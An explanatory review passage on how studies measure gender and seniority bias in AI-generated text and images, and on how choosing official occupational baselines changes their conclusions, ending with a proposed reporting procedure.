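Their sentences resemble the Italian ones, except that the Hindi pronoun is the same for men and women and the verb ending shows the gender. In Hindi, "The boss called the employee because she got lost" differs from the same sentence with "he" only in the endings of the last two words. Of the 100 prompts, 42 paired a male-typed job with a female-typed one, such as doctor and nurse, and 58 paired two male-typed jobs, such as boss and employee. The researchers counted a response as biased if the model missed the ambiguity and its answer changed with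 the verb ending.

GPT-4o was biased on 87.8% of all the prompts and Claude on 55.45%. Joshi and colleagues tested whether these rates were above 50% and found that Claude's was not significantly above it. The 50% threshold is generous, since a model that always recognised the ambiguity would score 0%.

For pairs of male-typed jobs, Joshi and colleagues report bias in 92.3% of GPT-4o's responses and 62.16% of Claude's, with the less powerful job going to the woman. The GPT-4o figure is hard to reconcile with others in the paper, which weakens it as evidence about authority. Elsewhere the paper gives 62% for GPT-4o on the same kind of pair. GPT-4o was biased on 95.2% of the 42 mixed pairs, so a rate of 92.3% on the other 58 would make its overall rate 93.5%, and a rate of 62% would make it 76%. Neither matches the 87.8% the paper reports. The 92.3% figure may cover only the pairs with a clear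 difference in authority.

The individual examples are more informative. When both jobs leaned male and neither person had authority over the other, as with a professor and a researcher, both models correctly answered that the sentence was ambiguous. This suggests that authority made a difference. But when the choice was between a manager and an inspector, GPT-4o took the tired woman to be the manager. The researchers point out that women hold about 20% of managerial roles in India and 11.75% of police jobs, so the model may have followed a difference in how male-dominated the two jobs are. With a prisoner and an inspector, it tended to identify the woman as the inspector, who has the authority.

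Language mattered at least as much as the choice of jobs. GPT-4o recognised the ambiguity in about two thirds of the English versions. In Hindi, 18.75% of its responses were unbiased when the sentences were in Hindi script, and 46% when the same sentences were in Latin letters, as many people write Hindi online. The Hindi percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the model would put a woman in the junior role in English. The researchers also recorded only the first answer to each prompt, although GPT-4o often changed its answer when asked again.

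### Senior and junior doctors in generated stories

The most direct test of rank keeps the job title and adds a word for the level. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, asked four models for 100-word stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses. They first used the titles alone, with 500 stories for each job and model. The table shows the percentage of stories that used "she".

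| Job | US workforce | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 88% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| doctor | 39% | 50% | 84% | 68% | 79% |
| surgeon | 18% | 36% | 80% | 64% | 59% |

Across these jobs of different status, women's share is highest among nurses and lowest among surgeons in all four models, as in the real workforce. But women's share of doctors and surgeons is far higher in the models than in the workforce, and in GPT-4 it is only 4 points lower for surgeons than for doctors. The models place women lower in this hierarchy in the sense that they make nearly all nurses women, but three of the four also make most surgeons women.

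To test the effect of rank, Menz and colleagues inserted "junior", "trainee" or "inexperienced" before the job in 300 stories, and "senior", "chief" or "experienced" in another 300. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, senior doctors and surgeons were women significantly less often than junior ones. Gemini Pro showed the same difference for doctors but not for surgeons, and GPT-4 showed no significant difference for either. All five significant differences were in the same direction that researchers had earlier reported for academic ranks in GPT-2.

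Both groups of stories contain an added adjective, so the presence of an adjective alone cannot explain the difference. The word "assistant", which complicates the comparison of assistant professors with professors, cannot explain it either. This makes the experiment a better test of rank than the GPT-2 one, although "experienced" and "inexperienced" describe a person's background more than their position.

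The effect of rank could even be larger than the measured gap between junior and senior. The models rarely used "she" for people with unflattering descriptions. Fewer than 12% of the "arrogant" doctors and surgeons were women, and "incompetent" usually had a similar effect. If the models also treat "inexperienced" as a mild criticism, that would reduce the number of women in the junior group and narrow the gap.

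The results for nurses provide little evidence about rank, because at least 92% were women with every description, which left almost no room for the share to vary. GPT-4's result doesn't establish that rank had no effect, because Menz and colleagues chose their sample to detect differences of about 15 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. They compared the three jobs with US census data, but not the ranks within them, so the study shows that some models linked seniority with men, but not whether they exaggerated a real difference.

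### Age and experience behind the same title

Two people can have the same job title and still differ in rank. Suppose a model writes résumés for two financial analysts, one a man with twelve years of experience and the other a woman with six. Neither title includes a rank, but a recruiter would probably consider him for a senior post and her for a middle one. Counting job titles would not show this difference. A difference in age can also suggest a difference in rank, since older workers have usually had more time to be promoted.

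In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for résumés in 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and implied age. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all. Within the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

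These gaps do not match the US workforce, where the researchers found no clear age difference between women and men. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women, so the result does not depend on the particular names.

The gap in experience is about what the gap in age would produce, since someone who graduated 1.3 years later would normally have about a year's less experience. The differences may therefore all follow from a single assumption, that women applicants are younger. A gap of less than a year in experience would rarely change anyone's rank, but it could matter to a few applicants near a cut-off, such as a post that requires five years.

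The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women, a difference of 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Relying on these scores in hiring would slightly favour young women for junior posts and older men for senior ones, even with no gendered or ranked titles in the data.

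Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for the link between age and gender inside GPT-2 Large. They took 3,495 words and phrases for people, including job titles, and compared each one's vector with those of 50 "female" and 50 "male" sentences, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy":

gender score = distance from the female sentences − distance from the male sentences

A higher score means the title lies closer to the male sentences. The researchers built an age score the same way, from sentences about young and old people. Across all titles, the two scores had a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the youngest and most female, while "chairman of the board" and "chief of staff" were among the oldest and most male. They found similar patterns in eight other models, including GPT-4.

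A correlation of 0.87 is very high, but it compares jobs with each other. It shows that the titles GPT-2 links with men are also the ones it links with age, not that it treats a female chief of staff as junior to a male one. "Chairman" is also a gendered title, so its spelling alone would move it towards the male end. For the older word embeddings, the words that defined old age were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" also describes rank.

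The link with job status comes from images rather than language models. One study compared the people shown in Google Images for 867 occupations with status ratings from about 1,000 people. Men were more likely to look older than women in images of high-status jobs, but the correlation was only 0.08. It was 0.11 with both earnings and an official measure of prestige. Squared, these correlations mean that status accounts for about 1% of the variation at most. Image generators can show a sharper difference at the top. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports that up to 90% of the heads of department in the generated images of anaesthesia and intensive care were men.

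### When women get the higher position

Some newer models give women the higher status when they write about a man and a woman together. Xu and Wang (*From Individuals to Interactions*, 2025) gave six models an image and a scenario with one male and one female character, and asked for a short profile of each character and a story. Some pairs had an explicit difference in rank, such as an attending physician and a general physician. They avoided pairs like doctor and nurse because those jobs suggest a gender. Other pairs were couples, teammates or a consultant and a client, with no built-in hierarchy.

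A second language model then read each story and decided which character had the higher status, if either did. The score was

(stories with the man higher − stories with the woman higher) ÷ stories with any difference in status.

GPT-4o scored −13% with one judging model and −25% with another, which means the woman had the higher status in 57% or 63% of the stories where status differed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 52% and 61%. On 100 stories that people also labelled, the two judging models matched the majority human label 82% and 86% of the time, so it is not surprising that they gave different effect sizes.

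Xu and Wang describe the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Phi-4, as favouring men. But in their table of overall results, Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured men with only one of the two judges, and Phi-4 favoured women with both.

These results point in the opposite direction from the Italian ones, but the tasks differ. A model could only match a pronoun to one of two jobs in the Italian sentences, whereas in a story it can also make one character more important than the other. All six models made the woman the main character more often than the man, and a judge may regard the main character as more important even if she isn't the other's boss. The preference also reversed in GPT-4o and Gemini when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank image, with both models leaning very slightly towards men.

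Asking models for an opinion gives yet another result, a preference for female managers. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed that "male managers tend to be more effective than female managers", and whether they agreed with the reverse statement, in 12 languages. They scored answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, then flipped the sign of answers to the reverse statement, so that a negative average would mean a preference for female managers. All ten models had negative averages, from −0.18 to −0.51.

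Nine of the ten models disagreed on average with both statements, and rejected the one favouring men more firmly. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers to the second statement were close to neutral. Guey and colleagues interpret the results as strong rejection of the claim for men and partial support for the claim for women, but their numbers contradict the second part. For example, GPT-5.2's average of −0.51 combines −2.00 for the first statement with +0.98 for the second after the sign was flipped. Its actual answers to the second statement therefore averaged −0.98, which is ordinary disagreement.

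This is good evidence that recent models avoid saying men make better managers, but weak evidence about which gender they associate with senior roles. A model can reject the general claim and still interpret "she" as the assistant in an ambiguous sentence.

Hiring tests come closer to a decision about someone's place in a company. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) focuses on Japan because many employers there divide staff into a management track and a clerical track. Women have traditionally entered the clerical track and hold only about 11% of managerial posts. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 female and 12 male names in turn. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored every candidate from 1 to 10 for a higher and a lower role: finance manager and secretary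 in finance, or doctor and nurse in healthcare.

With identical résumés, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. The difference was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. If the models were steering women towards lower positions, women's advantage should have been smaller or reversed for higher roles. The table shows the advantage as an effect size, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

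| Sector | Higher role | Lower role |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | finance manager, 0.207 | secretary, 0.264 |
| Healthcare | doctor, 0.220 | nurse, 0.171 |

Women had a slightly larger advantage for the lower role in finance and for the higher role in healthcare. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the type of role made little difference. This result is reasonable evidence that models don't strongly steer women into clerical work, at least when scoring one candidate at a time.

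The study provides less evidence about rank within a job because it compares different jobs, such as secretary and finance manager. It also treats nursing as the clerical-track role in healthcare, although nurses are neither clerical workers nor junior doctors. Testing rank would require pairing the same résumés with two levels of the same job, such as finance manager and junior finance manager.

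## Which official job category should a title be compared with?

Researchers should compare a title with the narrowest official category that covers the same work, and with several categories if the title is ambiguous. For example, "cleaner" could mean a janitor or a hotel maid. In the United States, women make up 36% of janitors and 86% of maids. A model that portrays most cleaners as women may look badly biased when compared with the figure for janitors, but almost exactly right when compared with the figure for maids.

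### How the official categories nest

The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the workforce into a few broad groups, then into narrower groups, and finally into detailed occupations. The table shows computer programmers at four of these levels in the 2025 figures.

| Category | Workers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Management, professional, and related occupations | 71.3 million | 52.2% |
| Professional and related occupations | 40.3 million | 57.3% |
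| Computer and mathematical occupations | 6.7 million | 27.5% |
| Computer programmers | 0.4 million | 18.5% |

If 20% of the programmers in a model's output were women, that share would be close to the official figure for programmers but far below the one for professional jobs.

Even the detailed occupations often don't match the titles people use. Waiters and waitresses share one category. Professors of every rank fall under "postsecondary teachers" (52.3% women), so a test of academic rank needs a baseline from another source, such as a faculty survey. Some other ranks do have separate categories, such as chefs and head cooks (26.4% women) and cooks (43.7% women).

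### How the GPT-2 study matched its titles

Kirk and colleagues matched GPT-2's titles to detailed occupations where they could. Before matching, they had merged nurse practitioner into nurse, although the official figures list them separately, and had kept assistant professor and professor apart, although the official figures combine them. Merging the nursing titles makes little difference, because women are 87.3% of registered nurses, 90.5% of nurse practitioners, and 87.6% of the two groups combined.

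Some of GPT-2's titles were narrower than the official category. Maid, housekeeper and cleaner all fell under "maids and housekeeping cleaners", and the researchers averaged GPT-2's predictions for the three. They call this step both averaging and combining, which can give different results. Suppose a model writes "maid" 400 times (95% women), "housekeeper" 50 times (90%) and "cleaner" 50 times (40%). The simple average of the three percentages is 75%, but 445 of the 500 workers, or 89%, are women. The 89% figure is the right one to compare with the official percentage, which is also based on all the workers in the category. For job share, the researcher has to add the titles' percentages together. If 6% of a model's women are maids, 1% housekeepers and 1% cleaners, 8% of them do this work.

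"Teacher" is broader than any detailed occupation, so Kirk and colleagues combined several kinds of teacher. Their list includes postsecondary, preschool and kindergarten, elementary and middle school, and special education teachers, but not secondary school teachers. In the 2025 figures, women make up 76.5% of these four groups combined, or 74.0% if secondary school teachers are added. A table published on Hugging Face uses "teacher" as the short name for elementary and middle school teachers only, who are 79.2% women. The share of women varies by only about five percentage points across these choices.

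The choice of category changes the baseline for job share more. Elementary and middle school teachers were 3.6% of employed women in 2025, while Kirk and colleagues' four kinds of teacher together were 5.5%. Their comparison of the most common jobs gives 4% for teachers among real women, which suggests they used the single category there. GPT-2 gave the job of teacher to 5% of women, slightly above the 3.6% baseline and slightly below the 5.5% one.

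"Manager" has the same problem on a larger scale. Kirk and colleagues considered the title too general for any detailed occupation and matched it to all management occupations, which were 41.8% women in 2025. Within that group, women's share ranges from 8.5% of construction managers to 79.6% of human resources managers. The Hugging Face table matches "manager" to "managers, all other", a category for managers not listed separately, which was 37.7% women in 2025. The gender share therefore again depends little on which of the two categories is chosen.

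The choice of category reverses the conclusion about job share. All management occupations employed 14.0% of working men in 2025, while "managers, all other" employed 3.9%. GPT-2 assigned the job of manager to 5% of men, which is slightly too many compared with "managers, all other" and far too few compared with all management occupations. Kirk and colleagues' list of the most common jobs puts managers at 4% of men and 3% of women, which fits only "managers, all other", even though their appendix names the broad group.

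The choice of category affects the comparison of how concentrated men's and women's jobs are. If the broad group replaced the narrow one and nothing else changed, the top five jobs would cover about 24% of real men instead of 14%, the same as in GPT-2's output. For real women, the figure would rise from 17% to about 25%, still well below GPT-2's 41%. These figures are rough because they combine 2019 and 2025 data, and a full recalculation would have to use broader categories for other jobs too. But they suggest that the evidence that GPT-2 exaggerates job concentration is stronger for women than for men.

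The researchers dropped six titles from the comparison. "Clerk" could refer to 25 different jobs in finance, law, hospitality and other fields, and "technician" was similarly vague. Dropping "clerk" is reasonable, because women are 33.7% of shipping, receiving and inventory clerks but 84.5% of billing and posting clerks. The researchers found no official entry for consultant, contractor, prostitute or translator. Leaving out "prostitute" was unavoidable, but it removed one of the titles that GPT-2 linked most strongly with women. The agreement with workforce data therefore covers only jobs with an official counterpart.

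### Scientist and assistant

A broad group can also hide large differences between jobs with similar titles. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of workers in 20 occupations with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They matched "scientist" to life, physical and social science occupations, which were 48% women in 2023, but note that women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists.

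Between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists looked female, depending on the version. This is 30 to 47 percentage points below the share of women in the whole group, but only 2 to 19 points below their share among physicists. The images show too few women by either baseline, but the size of the shortfall depends on what kind of scientist the model depicts.

Language-model studies use the same match. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3's scientists with the 2025 figures for this group, which was 49.4% women. About a third of its 1.86 million workers are technicians, research assistants or safety specialists, whom few people would call scientists. A narrower match is not always available, because the bureau publishes no percentage for an occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers, and there were only about 24,000 astronomers and physicists.

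"Assistant" is even less specific, because it describes a position relative to someone else and fits many kinds of work. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether 17 language models link 40 occupations with women and men in line with US statistics. Its baseline for "assistant" combines 15 official occupations, including physician assistants, teaching assistants, dental assistants and four kinds of secretary. Women made up 86% of all workers in these occupations in 2023. In 2025, their share of individual occupations ranged from 60.2% for physical therapist assistants and aides to 98.4% for medical secretaries.

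Kirk and colleagues matched "assistant" only to secretaries and administrative assistants. This makes sense for an office but not for a hospital, where an assistant may be a physician assistant, who examines and treats patients and has little in common with a secretary. In a sentence about a manager and an assistant, their narrower match is probably better.

Matching by shared words causes other problems in the same list. "Mechanic" combines mechanical engineers, who are 11.2% women, with car mechanics, who are 1.8% women. The four kinds of secretary that make up "secretary" are also counted under "assistant". "Accountant" and "auditor" share one official line, and "chief" and "CEO" share another, so the 40 occupations provide fewer than 40 independent comparisons.

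Matching errors can affect a study's overall result as well as its figures for single jobs. Ko and colleagues summarised each model with a fitted line:

score(job) = β × women's share of the job + β₀

The score is how often the model picks the job for a woman minus how often it picks it for a man. A slope β of 2 is treated as full agreement with the workforce, because the score would then rise from −1 to 1 as women's share of the job rose from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini came close, with slopes of 2.10 and 1.95 in two tests. Matching a title to the wrong official category gives the job the wrong share of women without changing its score. If such errors are random, they tend to flatten the slope, so the model seems to match the workforce less closely than it does.

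### One output, several baselines

Suppose a model writes 200 stories about "a cleaner", and the cleaner is a woman in 170 (85%) of them. The table compares that 85% with four baselines from 2025.

| Official category | Women | Model minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 86.4% | −1.4 points |
| Maids and janitors pooled | 54.9% | +30.1 points |
| All building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 41.3% | +43.7 points |
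| Janitors and building cleaners | 36.2% | +48.8 points |

The pooled figure weights each occupation by its number of workers, in thousands:

(1,392 × 86.4% + 2,341 × 36.2%) ÷ (1,392 + 2,341) = 54.9%.

With 200 stories, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the model's result is indistinguishable from the workforce figure when the baseline is maids, but far from it with the other baselines.

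Reading the stories can help to choose between these baselines. Suppose 180 of them take place in hotels and private homes and 20 in offices and schools. A baseline with the same mix would be

0.90 × 86.4% + 0.10 × 36.2% = 81.4% women.

The pooled baseline gives a gap of 30.1 points, which the mixed baseline splits into two parts. The model's preference for hotels and homes accounts for 26.5 points, and the remaining 3.6 points are within the margin of error. The model could still be stereotyping, since it may have chosen a hotel in many stories because it was already writing about a woman.

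Published studies treat the title "cleaner" differently. Kirk and colleagues matched it to maids. Ko and colleagues pooled maids and janitors and got 58% women, while Gupta and Brown pooled the same two occupations and got 46%. Both pooled figures are weighted averages of 2023 data from the same bureau. About half of the difference comes from the share of women among janitors, which Ko and colleagues list as 39% and Gupta and Brown as about 29%. The 2025 figure of 36.2% is closer to Ko and colleagues'. The rest of the difference probably comes from the weights. Gupta and Brown do not state theirs, but weighting their two percentages by 2025 employment would give about 51%, not 46%.

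The match also determined whether Ko and colleagues classified cleaner as a female or male job. They divided their occupations into the 20 with the most women and the 20 with the fewest, and had models choose between two occupations, one from each half. Cleaner, at 58% women, fell in the female half. If they had matched it to janitors alone, it would have fallen in the male half, and choosing it for a woman would have counted as going against the stereotype.

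Gupta and Brown's conclusion about cleaners holds despite the uncertainty about which job category to use for comparison. Only 8% to 20% of their generated cleaners looked female, which is below even their figure for janitors. When a model's output falls on the same side of every plausible baseline, the direction of the bias is clear even if its size is uncertain.

### A reporting procedure

These cases suggest five steps for a study in which a model names or describes workers.

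1. Keep every title exactly as the model wrote it, with the sentence around it, so that others can regroup the titles.
2. Publish a table that shows how each title was grouped, including the titles left out and the reason.
3. Report results with gendered forms counted separately and merged, since merging waitress with waiter changes the gender share but hardly affects women's concentration in a few jobs.
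4. Report each rank separately and all ranks pooled, with the weight of each rank in the pool, since a pooled figure can change only because the model uses a different mix of titles.
5. Name the official category and year behind every baseline, and give the lowest and highest plausible figures for an ambiguous title.

A grouping table could look like this, with 2025 figures.

| Title in the output | Job after merging | Form | Rank | Official category | Women |
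|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waitress | server | feminine | none | Waiters and waitresses | 69.8% |
| server | server | neutral | none | Waiters and waitresses | 69.8% |
| assistant professor | professor | neutral | assistant | Postsecondary teachers | 52.3% |
| nurse practitioner | nurse | neutral | advanced | Nurse practitioners | 90.5% |
| cleaner | cleaner | neutral | none | Janitors, or maids | 36.2% or 86.4% |
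| clerk | clerk | neutral | none | no single match | none |

Several studies do part of this. Kirk and colleagues published their full list of matches, as did Ko and colleagues, which is why others can find the problems in both lists. Gadhia and colleagues list the category for each of their 15 occupations and name the year.

The year of the data matters because both the percentages and the categories change. Women were 50.8% of bartenders in the figures that Döll and colleagues used, and 57.2% in 2025. The 2019 figures combined taxi drivers and chauffeurs, but the 2025 figures list taxi drivers separately (13.9% women) and group chauffeurs with shuttle drivers (29.4%). Kirk and colleagues could not match "translator" to a category, but there is now one for interpreters and translators (66.9%). A researcher who repeats the GPT-2 study with current data can't reuse its grouping table unchanged.

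### What the procedure costs

Counting titles separately leaves fewer examples of each. With 35 mentions, the minimum for a common job in the GPT-2 study, a gender share of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Splitting those mentions evenly among three titles raises the margin to about 29 points. Researchers can reduce the problem by applying any minimum count after merging titles, and by collecting more output for the titles they care about most.

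Official figures for small occupations are also uncertain, because they come from a household survey. Gupta and Brown give women's share of judges as 34% in 2023. The 2025 figure is 50.5%, for a category of only 57,000 workers, and a real change of that size in two years is unlikely. The 2025 figures also put women at 100.0% of skincare specialists and 0.0% of brickmasons and other masons, and it would be unreasonable to require a model to match those exactly. Averaging several years would give steadier baselines, but only where the categories have stayed the same.

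In Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues' study, Llama 3 Instruct produced about 11,600 distinct English titles, too many to match by hand. The common titles matter most, however. Fewer than 70 jobs made up 90% of GPT-2's completions for either gender. Software can sort the rest, but it makes errors. Tests on German titles found that it can suggest different categories for the masculine and feminine forms of the same job.

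The procedure also leaves decisions to the researcher, such as whether a housekeeper and a janitor do the same job. Reporting several versions of each result makes those decisions visible, but it also makes it easier to emphasise whichever version looks most striking. Choosing the main grouping and baseline before looking at the model's output would limit that selective emphasis. Having two people independently match the titles to job categories would show how often they disagree.
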